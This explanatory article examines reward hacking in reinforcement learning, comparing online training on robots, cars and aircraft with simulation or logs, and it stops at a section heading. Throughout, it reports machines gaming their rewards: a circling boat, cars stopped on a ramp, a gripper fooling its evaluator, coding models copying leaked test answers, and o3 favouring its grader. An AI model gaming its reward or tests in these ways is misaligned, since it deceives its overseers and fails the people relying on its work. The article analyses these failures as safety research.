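# Harms of reward hacking when robots, cars and aircraft learn on real hardware, compared with training in simulation

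## Reward hacking, and what "online" and "offline" training mean

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns a task by trial and error, without being shown the correct move. The designers write a reward function, a rule that scores what the machine does, and a training algorithm changes the machine's behaviour to maximise the total score. Researchers have used the method to play backgammon and Go, steer stratospheric balloons and teach robots to walk.

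Machines that learn this way sometimes earn a high reward by doing something their designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Many researchers train their machines in simulation, where bad behaviour damages nothing. A robot, car or aircraft that learns while it moves can do real damage. Whether this makes reward hacking worse on real hardware, and easier to fix in simulation, depends on facts about learning, physics and engineering, and on the meaning of some terms that researchers use loosely.

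### How reinforcement learning works

A small robot makes the basic terms concrete. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, describe a four-legged machine of 1.2 kilograms that learns to walk back and forth inside a circle. At each step it receives 24 numbers, among them the angles and speeds of its joints. It answers with an action, which here means eight position commands, one for each hip and knee. The policy is the rule that maps what the machine senses to what it does. An overhead camera tracks the robot's position $p_t$, and the reward at step $t$ is

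$$r_t = (p_t - p_{t-1})^\top u_t$$

or in words, the distance the robot has just covered in the wanted direction $u_t$. Standing still earns nothing, and walking the wrong way earns a negative number.

Training is a loop. The policy acts, the algorithm records what happened and what reward followed, and it adjusts the policy so that actions with better results become more likely. Then the loop starts again. The quantity that training tries to make large is the expected sum of rewards over time:

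$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ the state of the machine and its surroundings, $a_t$ the action, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The designers' wishes enter this formula only through the reward function $r$, so any wish left out of $r$ has no influence on which behaviour training favours.

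A learner that only repeated its best action so far would never discover a better one, so the algorithms also explore by trying actions that do not currently look best. Lupu and colleagues ran two algorithms on the Open Ant. One chose actions at random about a quarter of the time. The other began each run with 2,000 random steps, which took roughly four minutes, instead of the usual 5,000. The shorter phase sped up learning and reduced the random movements that might have damaged the robot. Both algorithms produced a walking robot in about an hour.

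### Reward hacking and two failures that resemble it

A reward function only approximates the objective its designers intend. Reward hacking means gaining high reward in a way that fails or harms that objective, and a behaviour that does this is an exploit. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists reward hacking as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. It describes cases where the objective the designer writes down has an easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* formally defines the problem as a stand-in reward rising while the true reward falls.

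The best-known case of reward hacking comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program they trained to play it. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. Instead, the program steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a wide circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

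Circling was the better policy by the only measure that training used, so learning had not failed. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, which rewards intermediate steps to make the final goal easier to learn, and explains that such rewards can change which policy is best. If so, longer training would not have sent the boat to the finish line, but a different reward function might have. The fires and collisions did no real damage because they happened in a video game.

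Unsafe exploration is harm from trying an action whose effects are unknown, and it can happen even under a perfect reward function. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot that experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The reward function may well penalize this, but only after the damage has occurred.

A simulator exploit, by contrast, earns reward only because the simulated physics is wrong. In early work on the Open Ant, some policies made the simulated robot slide forward by jittering its feet very fast, which the physical robot could not do. The designers wanted forward movement, so the fault was in the model of how feet touch the ground.

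These failures need different repairs. A reward hack requires a new reward function, and unsafe exploration requires limits on what the machine may try. To address the jittering feet, Lupu and colleagues changed the settings that control how soft and springy the simulated contacts are. The distinction also matters for interpreting accidents. A robot that breaks its own leg while learning may have been exploring, or it may have been repeating behavior that earned high reward, and only the second is evidence of reward hacking. On a real machine, exploration and reward hacking can also coincide, because a learner finds exploits by exploring.

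### Three ways to train

Online training on hardware updates the policy while the physical machine acts, using the results of those actions. The Open Ant learned this way in 80-minute trials. The experimenters occasionally freed its legs from the power cable and once stopped to repair a broken leg, which took less than ten minutes.

In simulated training, the policy learns inside a computer model of the machine and its surroundings. The same group trained 2,304 policies for a simulated Ant, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours, or more than three years of robot time in total, with no wear on any robot. They then ran ten of these policies on the physical machine as frozen policies, meaning that the policies no longer changed once the machine was in use. All ten walked in the right direction, though the one that scored best in simulation came sixth on hardware.

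Much current robotics work follows this approach. In *VLaRL*, Saito, Kim and colleagues (2026) start from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. They train a second policy in simulation to correct the model's imprecise handling of objects, then run both on real robots without further learning. They avoid reinforcement learning on real robots because it is "costly and safety-critical".

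Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from logs, so it needs neither a moving machine nor a simulator. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition. Another policy is used to collect a dataset once, training never adds to it, and the new policy acts only after training is over. Part of the appeal is safety, since Levine and colleagues call the usual cycle of acting and learning expensive in robotics and dangerous in autonomous driving. They treat simulation as a separate approach and see its popularity as evidence that learning from logs still had far to go, because nobody would build a detailed simulator by hand if recorded data were enough.

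### What papers mean by "online"

Control engineers usually call something "online" if it happens while the equipment is running. In machine-learning papers, training is online when the current policy gathers fresh data, whether from a physical machine or a simulation. For example, *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses "online fine-tuning" for training on a set of simulated tasks that includes a lunar lander and a unicycle. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) describe a policy that learns "directly from interaction with the environment", where the environment is Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot.

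A policy that hacked its reward in either of those settings would break nothing. A finding about "online reinforcement learning" is therefore about physical machines only if a real machine moved during the training.

Two related terms, "off-policy" and "batch", add to the confusion. An off-policy algorithm can learn from data that other policies produced, but it often keeps collecting more. One of the Open Ant's two algorithms, for example, was off-policy but learned on the robot itself. "Batch" learning sometimes means learning from a fixed dataset and sometimes repeated rounds of collection. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis on learning from limited data, avoids the word for this reason.

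For physical harm, the important distinction is between online training on hardware and training in simulation or from logs. Offline correction here means that engineers using either simulation or logs find and repair a flaw in the reward, the simulator or the policy before the changed policy moves a real machine.

### Learning before use and during use

It also matters when the learning takes place. Lupu and colleagues distinguish design time, before a system goes into regular use, from run time, when it is in use. They take this distinction from two 2025 conference talks by the computer scientists Leslie Kaelbling and Richard Sutton. A robot that trains in a fenced arena and then works with a frozen policy has learned on hardware at design time, whereas a car that kept changing its policy on public roads would be learning at run time. Either machine could wreck itself, but the car would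 be learning among people who never agreed to take part.

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, is a prominent advocate of run-time learning. In a May lecture reported by The Tech (2026), he argued that the key to true AI is agents that keep learning once deployed. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, he has since started a company, Oak Lab, around learning from run-time experience. The practical case for run-time learning is that designers cannot foresee everything, and a frozen policy cannot adjust to changes they missed. The Open Ant, for example, wore holes in its feet and scraped a fine dust off the fibreboard floor as it walked, and the dust changed the friction.

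Engineers have built machines that adjust themselves in operation since the 1950s, under the name of adaptive control. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, quote a definition from 1957: an adaptive system monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters in the direction of better performance. The motive was flight. Fast aircraft meet such a wide range of conditions that an autopilot with fixed settings might work in only a small part of it. An early method, the "MIT rule" of 1958, changes a setting $\theta$ at the rate

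$$\dot\theta = -k\, e\, \nabla_\theta e$$

where $e$ is the gap between what the aircraft does and what a reference model predicts it should do, and $k$ sets the speed of adjustment. The rule pushes $\theta$ in whichever direction shrinks the square of the gap. Engineers soon learned that it could make a system unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement, and *Regret Analysis* (2025) recalls that an experimental X-15 aircraft with an early "adaptive" controller crashed in 1967. The field also met the problem of exploration early. In 1960 the control theorist Feldbaum pointed out that a controller facing an uncertain system has to probe it in order to learn and also be cautious in order to keep it stable, and that too much of either spoils the other.

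Adaptive control is good evidence about the dangers of learning during operation, but weaker evidence about reward hacking. An adaptive controller of this type is given a reference, and tracking it closely is most of what the engineers want. A score like the one in the boat race leaves far more room for unintended behaviour.

### The claim in five premises

The claim is that reward hacking does more harm in online training on hardware, and that engineers can correct it more easily offline. This claim rests on five premises, and only some of them may hold for a given machine.

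1. Learners find exploits. Amodei and colleagues trace reward hacking to general causes, such as sensors that show only part of the task, and expect it to become more common as machines and their surroundings grow more complex. This premise applies to every way of training, so on its own it does not favour simulation.

2. On hardware, the machine acts out an exploit before anyone recognises it. A rising score is also what success looks like, so the number by itself raises no alarm, and training meanwhile strengthens whatever behaviour produced it.

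3. Some effects cannot be reset. A simulator returns everything to its starting state at once, while on a physical robot somebody has to do it by hand. That is only a nuisance. The premise needs something stronger, a state from which nobody can restore the machine or its surroundings at acceptable cost, as when a robot helicopter flies into the ground.

4. The machine has enough energy to break things or injure people. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) considers robot arms that apply high torque, or turning force, and so may break the object they are handling, something nearby or themselves. Its method assumes that lower torque means less damage, which makes this premise a matter of degree. The Open Ant, light and built so that its legs cannot strike each other, barely satisfies it. A car plainly does.

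5. Offline, the same flaw costs mainly computation, and engineers can repair it before use. This holds only for flaws that show up in the simulator or the data, and only if someone looks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), researchers trained a program to create dangerous situations for a simulated mobile robot, and it piled up reward by creating moderately risky ones over and over. The price was extra computing time. When they rewarded only the riskiest moment of each run, they found no more hacking in their tests. The humanoid in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had more to lose. Its designers first rewarded it for bracing with its arms as it fell, and in simulation it rammed them straight against the ground, which would probably have broken the joints of a real robot. They chose a different reward.

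## How a learner finds an exploit and repeats it

Two of the five premises, that learners find exploits and that training then strengthens them, concern learning itself. Mathematical results show that nearly every imperfect reward function allows an exploit. Whether a machine finds the exploit, and how much of its time it then spends using it, depends on how training works step by step.

### When a reward function is hackable

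Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a work also published with "Gaming" as the last word of its title, compare two reward functions. The true reward would score the intended objective exactly. The proxy is the reward function that the designers actually wrote and that training uses. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the expected total reward, or return, of a policy $\pi$ under each. For a given environment and a given set of policies, the pair is hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

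$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In words, changing from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score and worsens the outcome. If no two policies in the set are related this way, the proxy and true reward are unhackable, and raising the proxy's return can never lower the true return.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. A reward of one point each for the attic and the bedroom, with nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores one point and cleaning only the other two rooms scores none, although two clean rooms are better than one. Rewarding all three rooms equally is also hackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then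 scores two points and cleaning the kitchen scores one, although the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two rooms together are worth 2.5.

This robot either cleans a room or leaves it, so it has only eight policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that separates good policies from bad without copying the true ranking. Most modern learners instead choose from a continuous range of policies, which give each action a probability that training adjusts by small amounts. Over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same return, so that a learner can learn nothing from it.

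The reason is geometric. A policy's return is the reward for each action in each state, multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the visit count, with later visits counting for less. Return is a linear function of the visit counts, so each reward function has one direction in which return increases fastest. If these directions differ at all for the proxy and true rewards, some small change in visit counts raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. When every nearby policy is available, one of them makes that change. Considering only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, or only policies that are almost deterministic, does not avoid the problem, because the theorem covers both sets.

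The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends on the current step rather than on the whole history. A robot with continuous joint angles fits these assumptions only approximately. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition "arguably too strict", because a pair of rewards counts as hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite order, however small the loss and however unlikely the learner is to reach those policies. They add that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a pair is hackable does not settle whether the resulting policy will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. The theorem therefore implies that designers can almost never rule out exploits by writing the reward carefully, but it gives no estimate of how often learners find exploits or how much harm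 they cause.

### The wheel-spinning robot

An invented example shows how training gets from honest work to an exploit. A small robot delivers parcels inside a building. Deliveries are too infrequent to learn from quickly, so the designers give it one unit of reward per metre, as counted by its wheels. Driving honestly, it slows down for doors, corners and people, and averages 0.4 metres per second. If it presses against a wall with its wheels spinning, the counter registers 1.0 metre per second. Over an hour:

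$$0.4 \times 3{,}600 = 1{,}440 \qquad\qquad 1.0 \times 3{,}600 = 3{,}600$$

Pressing against the wall earns two and a half times as much reward as the intended driving, but it delivers nothing and puts a steady load on the motor and the wall. This meets the definition of a hackable pair, where $\pi$ is the intended driving and $\pi'$ is pressing against the wall.

For simplicity, we can divide the robot's time into ten-second stretches. In each stretch, it either drives as intended and earns 4 units of reward, or presses against the wall and earns 10. At the start, it presses against the wall only through exploration, in one stretch out of a hundred.

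1. The robot tries a random steering command, meets the wall and keeps its motor running. The wheels slip and the counter adds 10 units.
2. The algorithm compares this with the average stretch, which earns $0.99 \times 4 + 0.01 \times 10 = 4.06$ units. The stretch at the wall came out 5.94 above average, and an honest stretch comes out 0.06 below it.
3. The algorithm makes above-average behaviour more likely and below-average behaviour less likely. If $p$ is the probability of pressing against the wall and $\alpha$ the step size, one standard rule changes the odds like this:

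$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\alpha(10-4)}$$

4. The robot acts on the new policy, reaches the wall more often, and the loop begins again.

With a step size of about 0.116, each update doubles the odds. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, the policy changes as follows.

| Updates | Time against the wall | Reward recorded per hour | Metres really driven per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
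| 0 | 1% | 1,462 | 1,426 |
| 3 | 7% | 1,601 | 1,332 |
| 7 | 56% | 2,658 | 628 |
| 10 | 91% | 3,410 | 127 |
| 14 | 99% | 3,587 | 9 |

After three updates the recorded reward has risen by almost a tenth, which looks like success, and the robot still drives nearly as far as before. Real training is noisier, and the odds would not double so neatly, but any rule that reinforces behavior scoring above average has the same tendency. None of the four steps uses information about parcels.

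A real robot also has to get to the wall before it can press against it. Many algorithms handle this by storing an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Sarsa, a classic method from the 1990s, corrects the estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The high reward at the wall first raises the estimate for the spot right beside it. On later visits that higher estimate raises the one for a spot further back, and so on, until turning towards the wall looks worthwhile from the far end of the corridor. Here the detour doesn't even cost anything, because the wheels also earn reward on the way.

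*Maco-RL* (2026) gives figures for how strongly reward can favour an exploit. Some AI models learning programming tasks copied the answers from files left in the test environment. In one early run, copying occurred in 12.33 percent of all attempts at one set of tasks, but in 42.84 percent of the attempts that earned a positive reward. An algorithm that learns from rewarded attempts would therefore encounter the exploit about three and a half times as often as one that learns equally from all attempts. The developers removed the leaked answers and protected the test files. These agents only wrote code and could not damage hardware, but reward selects for exploits in the same way when a robot is learning.

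A learner may need luck to find an exploit. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that was trained to reach for targets and could tamper with its own reward inside a certain region, as if holding down a button. Random movement was very unlikely to reveal this. The arm typically discovered the exploit only when a target happened to lie inside the region, but then it consistently learned to use it. A robot that keeps learning at work could therefore behave well for months before finding an exploit, since each further hour of exploration is another chance to find one.

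The same researchers also simulated a faulty sensor, modelled on failures in real legged robots. If the machine hit something with enough speed and force, the fault added a bonus of ten times the contact force. A learner that received this bonus did worse at the actual task than one that did not.

### Why exploits recur and exploration errors mostly don't

When exploration leads to an error that the reward function penalises, the algorithm makes that error less likely, and most algorithms explore less as training goes on. An exploit instead becomes more frequent with training. At the start of the example, exploration puts the delivery robot against the wall for 36 seconds in each hour. Fourteen updates later, the robot spends almost the whole hour there, about a hundred times as long.

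This argument concerns frequency rather than severity. One exploratory command can wreck a helicopter, while a thousand repetitions of some exploit may do less damage. The argument also assumes that the reward function accounts for the error. If a robot scratches the furniture while exploring and the designers left furniture out of the reward, training neither discourages nor encourages the scratching.

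Repeating an exploit also keeps the learner from gathering experience of its real task. By the fourteenth update, the delivery robot spends only about 22 seconds of each hour driving, so it collects hardly any data that could help it improve at deliveries. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this problem in a small grid world, where a flawed reward function rewards a robot for visiting a sprinkler. The best policy under that function is to go to the sprinkler and stay there. An existing method that corrects a reward function using examples of the robot's current behaviour did not improve performance, because all the examples came from around the sprinkler and the method only changed the reward there. The paper's own repair method succeeded with relatively little human feedback.

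### Harmless exploits

Repetition multiplies whatever an exploit does, and sometimes that is nothing. Suppose the delivery robot lost points for every bump and gained few for driving. It might learn to stand still, and a robot standing in a corridor is probably safer than one carrying parcels between people's legs. If honest work causes harm at an average rate $h_w$ per hour, and the exploit at a rate $h_e$, a learner that spends a share $p$ of its time on the exploit causes

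$$H = (1-p)\,h_w + p\,h_e$$

Training that raises $p$ makes things worse only if $h_e$ is larger than $h_w$, so it is wrong to claim that every exploit is dangerous.

Whether a learner settles into staying safely still depends partly on what its designers reward. Designers build machines to get things done, so they tend to reward activity, and idleness scores badly. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. In one check, they calculated which of two drives each reward function scores higher, choosing drives that people would clearly rank the same way. Seven of nine reward functions scored a drive that crashes halfway higher than a car that stays idle. These are calculations about research prototypes and involved no actual crashes. Still, they suggest that a car trained on most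 of these rewards would have little reason to stay safely still.

Standing still is also safe only for machines that need no power to stay in place. A wheeled robot that ran its battery flat this way would just stay parked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook that calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue", gives the example of a drone rewarded for coverage, which hovers near its users and collects the reward while its battery drains to a dangerous level.

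### Stopped cars and sudden changes

Stopping is also the exploit in an influential early experiment on how reward hacking changes as learners become more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated cars merging from a ramp onto a highway. A learned policy controlled some of the cars, and a standard model of human driving controlled the rest. The objective was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed, which seems similar. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to brake for merging cars. The average commute became much longer, because the cars on the ramp never completed their trips.

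The traffic merge was one of several simulated tasks. The others were a highway bottleneck, a city setting its rules during the COVID pandemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Across these, Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed reward functions of three types:

- Misweighting keeps the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance, for example by penalising hard acceleration too little.
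- An ontological error measures the wrong thing in place of the right one, such as speed instead of commuting time.
- A scope error measures the right thing in too small an area. A city that monitors traffic only on its highways may push the congestion into side streets.

Pan and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. With five of the nine reward functions, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases it fell abruptly, as with the stopped cars, and they call these abrupt changes phase transitions. In the traffic task, giving the policy finer control of acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the proxy stayed about the same. In Riverraid, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one.

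Two further results suggest that engineers might not notice an exploit in time. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even where hacking occurred, so a designer who checked that high scores usually went with good results would have found nothing wrong. Pan and colleagues also built simple detectors that compared a suspect policy's actions with those of a trusted one. On at least one task, each detector scored under 60 percent on a measure where guessing gives 50.

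All of this happened in simulation, and the other four reward functions produced no such fall. In one version of Riverraid, where the reward favoured surviving without shooting, larger networks did better by the true measure too, though some policies exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. Pan and colleagues trained each network separately, so the sudden drops are differences between networks of different sizes and do not show a single robot changing its behaviour overnight. They do suggest that a company that replaces its robots' small network with a larger one cannot assume that the old test results still hold.

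Atari games provide better evidence of a collapse within one training run. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an experiment in which a program learned from a frozen model of what people had approved of. That model's score kept rising while the real game score fell sharply.

Recent work mostly concerns language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) followed OpenAI's o3 model through four stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers another, and later versions sided more with the grader. This supports the idea that more reinforcement learning makes a system more inclined to pursue whatever its grader scores, and the evidence comes from a real production run, which Pan and colleagues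 did not have. It is hard to say how strongly this applies to a robot arm, since a walking policy with a few thousand parameters presumably cannot represent its grader explicitly, as a language model can. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses the correlation problem by training a policy against a set of plausible reward functions instead of one.

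### A bicycle, a gripper and a line-follower

Of the three older robotics cases that writers on reward hacking often treat as alike, only one involved a physical machine.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used Sarsa to teach a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first attempts, they rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it. The bicycle rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Suppose the reward was one unit per metre of approach. A circle with a 50-metre radius brings the bicycle about 100 metres closer to a distant goal and then takes it back, so each lap earns about 100 units. Ten laps earn as much as riding to a goal a kilometre away, and the bicycle can keep circling indefinitely. The Open Ant's reward function subtracts reward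 for movement in the wrong direction, so a full lap would earn zero.

Randløv and Alstrøm call their task a "real-world problem" and their method "online", but the bicycle was a mathematical model. Nobody fell off.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system in which a person repeatedly picks the better of two short video clips. The system fits a reward function to these choices and uses reinforcement learning to train a policy on it. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the evaluator as if it was holding the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. Leike and colleagues argue that people who give feedback throughout training can spot attempts to hack the reward and correct them. But this exploit worked even though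 a person was giving feedback throughout, because the camera view didn't show depth clearly enough.

*Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004) describes a case on real hardware, in which an autonomous Lego robot ran Sarsa on board to learn to follow a marked path. The robot could go forward, left or right, and earned reward for staying on the path. It had no reverse, but it could zigzag slowly backwards by alternating two combinations of moves. It learned to go up and down the straight first section, where staying on the path was easy, instead of continuing around the bends. The robot had too few sensors to support a reward based purely on its position along the path, so the fix was to add a reward for choosing to go forward.

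This is direct evidence that a learner on real hardware can find an exploit its designer did not foresee and keep repeating it. It is weak evidence of harm, because the machine was a slow toy that anyone could have picked up and put back at the start, and the exploit kept it on the easiest part of its track.

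## Outcomes that cannot be undone

The Lego robot's exploit only wasted time, but a crash can destroy a helicopter. The claim's third premise depends on this difference, which learning theorists have defined exactly.

### Traps

Theorists describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. An MDP is communicating if, from every state, some policy can reach every other state. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, point out that a better policy can then always correct a poor decision by leading back to an earlier state. Many real tasks lack this property. Yu and Heidt give the examples of a robot that goes down a slope too steep to climb again and one that takes a risky route and permanently damages its components.

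A one-way step is not always bad. A robot that rolls down a ramp into a second warehouse with just as much work to do has lost nothing. The definition of a trap therefore has to include how well the machine can do afterwards. Let $g^*(s)$ be the highest long-run average reward that any policy can earn from state $s$:

$$g^*(s) = \max_\pi \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r(s_t, a_t)\,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

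A step from $s$ to $s'$ leads into a trap if $g^*(s') < g^*(s)$, meaning that the machine can no longer get back to states as good as the ones it left. The thesis *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calls a task "irrecoverable" if its separate regions differ in the best average, $g^*$. The irreversible outcomes in the third premise are traps that nobody can undo at acceptable cost.

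Whether a state is a trap also depends on the reward function. Suppose the delivery robot that earns reward for turning its wheels knocks someone over and breaks their hip. The injury is a permanent loss under the true reward, but the robot can still earn 3,600 units of proxy reward an hour by turning its wheels against the wall, so training gives it no reason to avoid the next collision. If its wheel counter breaks instead, the robot can no longer earn proxy reward, even though it can still carry parcels.

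### Why learning guarantees assume that mistakes can be repaired

Theorists measure the cost of learning by regret, the reward a learner loses compared with the best policy. Over $m$ steps, the regret of a policy $\pi$ is

$$R_m(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right]$$

The usual standard for successful learning is sublinear regret, meaning that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $m$, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. A learner can make many mistakes and still meet this standard, as long as it recovers from them. A mistake that wastes 100 steps reduces total reward by 1 percent over 10,000 steps, and by 0.01 percent over a million.

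*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a small example to show why a learner cannot be guaranteed to avoid a trap. In one environment, action $a$ earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action $b$ leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment is identical except that $a$ and $b$ are swapped. Before its first move, the learner cannot tell which environment it is in. If it always starts with $a$, it earns nothing in the second environment. If it tosses a fair coin, it loses half of the possible reward on average in each. No strategy guarantees a smaller loss in both, and more time does not help. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces a version of this example, with actions leading to "heaven" and "hell", to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter.

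Most published guarantees therefore rule out traps in some way. Some assume that the task is communicating, meaning that every state can be reached from every other. Even *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) assumes that the learner starts among states that can all be reached from one another. Others divide time into episodes and return the learner to its starting state after each one, as a simulator does. Still others compare the learner only with the best policy from the state it has reached, so a wrecked robot counts as doing perfectly well because no policy could do better from that state.

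Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, give a general form of the assumption that a learner can recover from its mistakes. They compare a learner that always follows the best policy with one that follows the worst policy for some time and then switches to the best. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected future rewards shrinks to zero over time. In recoverable environments, and under mild conditions on how the learner discounts later rewards, regret grows more slowly than time for any learner whose behaviour converges to the best. Without recoverability, worst-case regret grows in proportion to time.

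These guarantees are of little use for a robot that can break. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to satisfy them for broad classes of tasks eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

### A risk of one in a thousand

Suppose each training episode carries a 0.1 percent chance of an irreversible outcome, independently of the others. The chance of at least one in 1,000 episodes is

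$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} = 1 - 0.368 = 0.632$$

or about 63 percent.

| Episodes | Chance of at least one irreversible outcome |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

A laboratory with only one robot will probably have to end training early. On average, the robot completes about 632 of the 1,000 planned episodes. If ten robots share the episodes, the chance of losing at least one is still 63 percent, but the others can carry on. A simulated robot also crashes about once in 1,000 episodes on average, but the simulator resets and the learner completes all 1,000. The crash wastes at most one episode and gives the learner an example of what to avoid.

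Keeping the total risk of failure over 1,000 episodes to 1 percent requires a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per episode. Showing by trial alone that a robot is that safe, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 300,000 episodes in a row without a failure, or seven months of continuous running at one minute per episode. A simulator can run that many episodes quickly, but they only test the robot against the simulated physics.

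The risk need not stay constant, and reward hacking can make it grow. If $p_t$ is the risk in episode $t$, the chance of surviving all $n$ episodes is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - p_t)$$

If the risk of an irreversible outcome starts at 0.1 percent per episode and halves after every hundred episodes, as it might for an exploration error that training discourages, the chance of at least one such outcome in 1,000 episodes is 18 percent. If the risk instead doubles after every hundred episodes, because the robot spends more and more of its time on an exploit, the chance passes 95 percent by episode 500. These rates are invented, and many exploits carry no such risk. A learner may also come to avoid an exploit that ends in a crash, since a wrecked robot earns no further reward, but if it learns only by trial and error, it has to crash before it can learn this.

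### Restoring the policy and restoring the world

A policy is stored as numbers in a file, so engineers can save a copy before each day's training and reload it in seconds if the day goes badly. Reloading the file removes what the machine learned that day but doesn't reverse its physical actions. In on-road training, for instance, an "undo" command can restore the policy from before an episode, but it leaves the car and the traffic where they are.

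In a simulator, the policy and the world are both stored as numbers, so one command can restore both. Learning from logs doesn't change the world. Training on hardware is the only case where restoring the policy leaves its effects on the world in place.

Loading an old policy does not remove the cause of an exploit. If the engineers return the delivery robot to its third update, when it spent 7 percent of its time against the wall, but do not change the reward function, seven more updates bring it back to 91 percent. The old policy may also no longer suit the robot's surroundings. Dust from the Open Ant's feet changed the friction of the board it walked on, so a policy saved when the board was clean would have to control the robot on a dusty surface.

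On the other hand, if a fall down a stairwell destroys a robot, its owners can load the saved policy into a replacement and lose none of the training. For a laboratory with cheap robots and plenty of spares, training on hardware becomes more like training in simulation, though it is slower and more expensive.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

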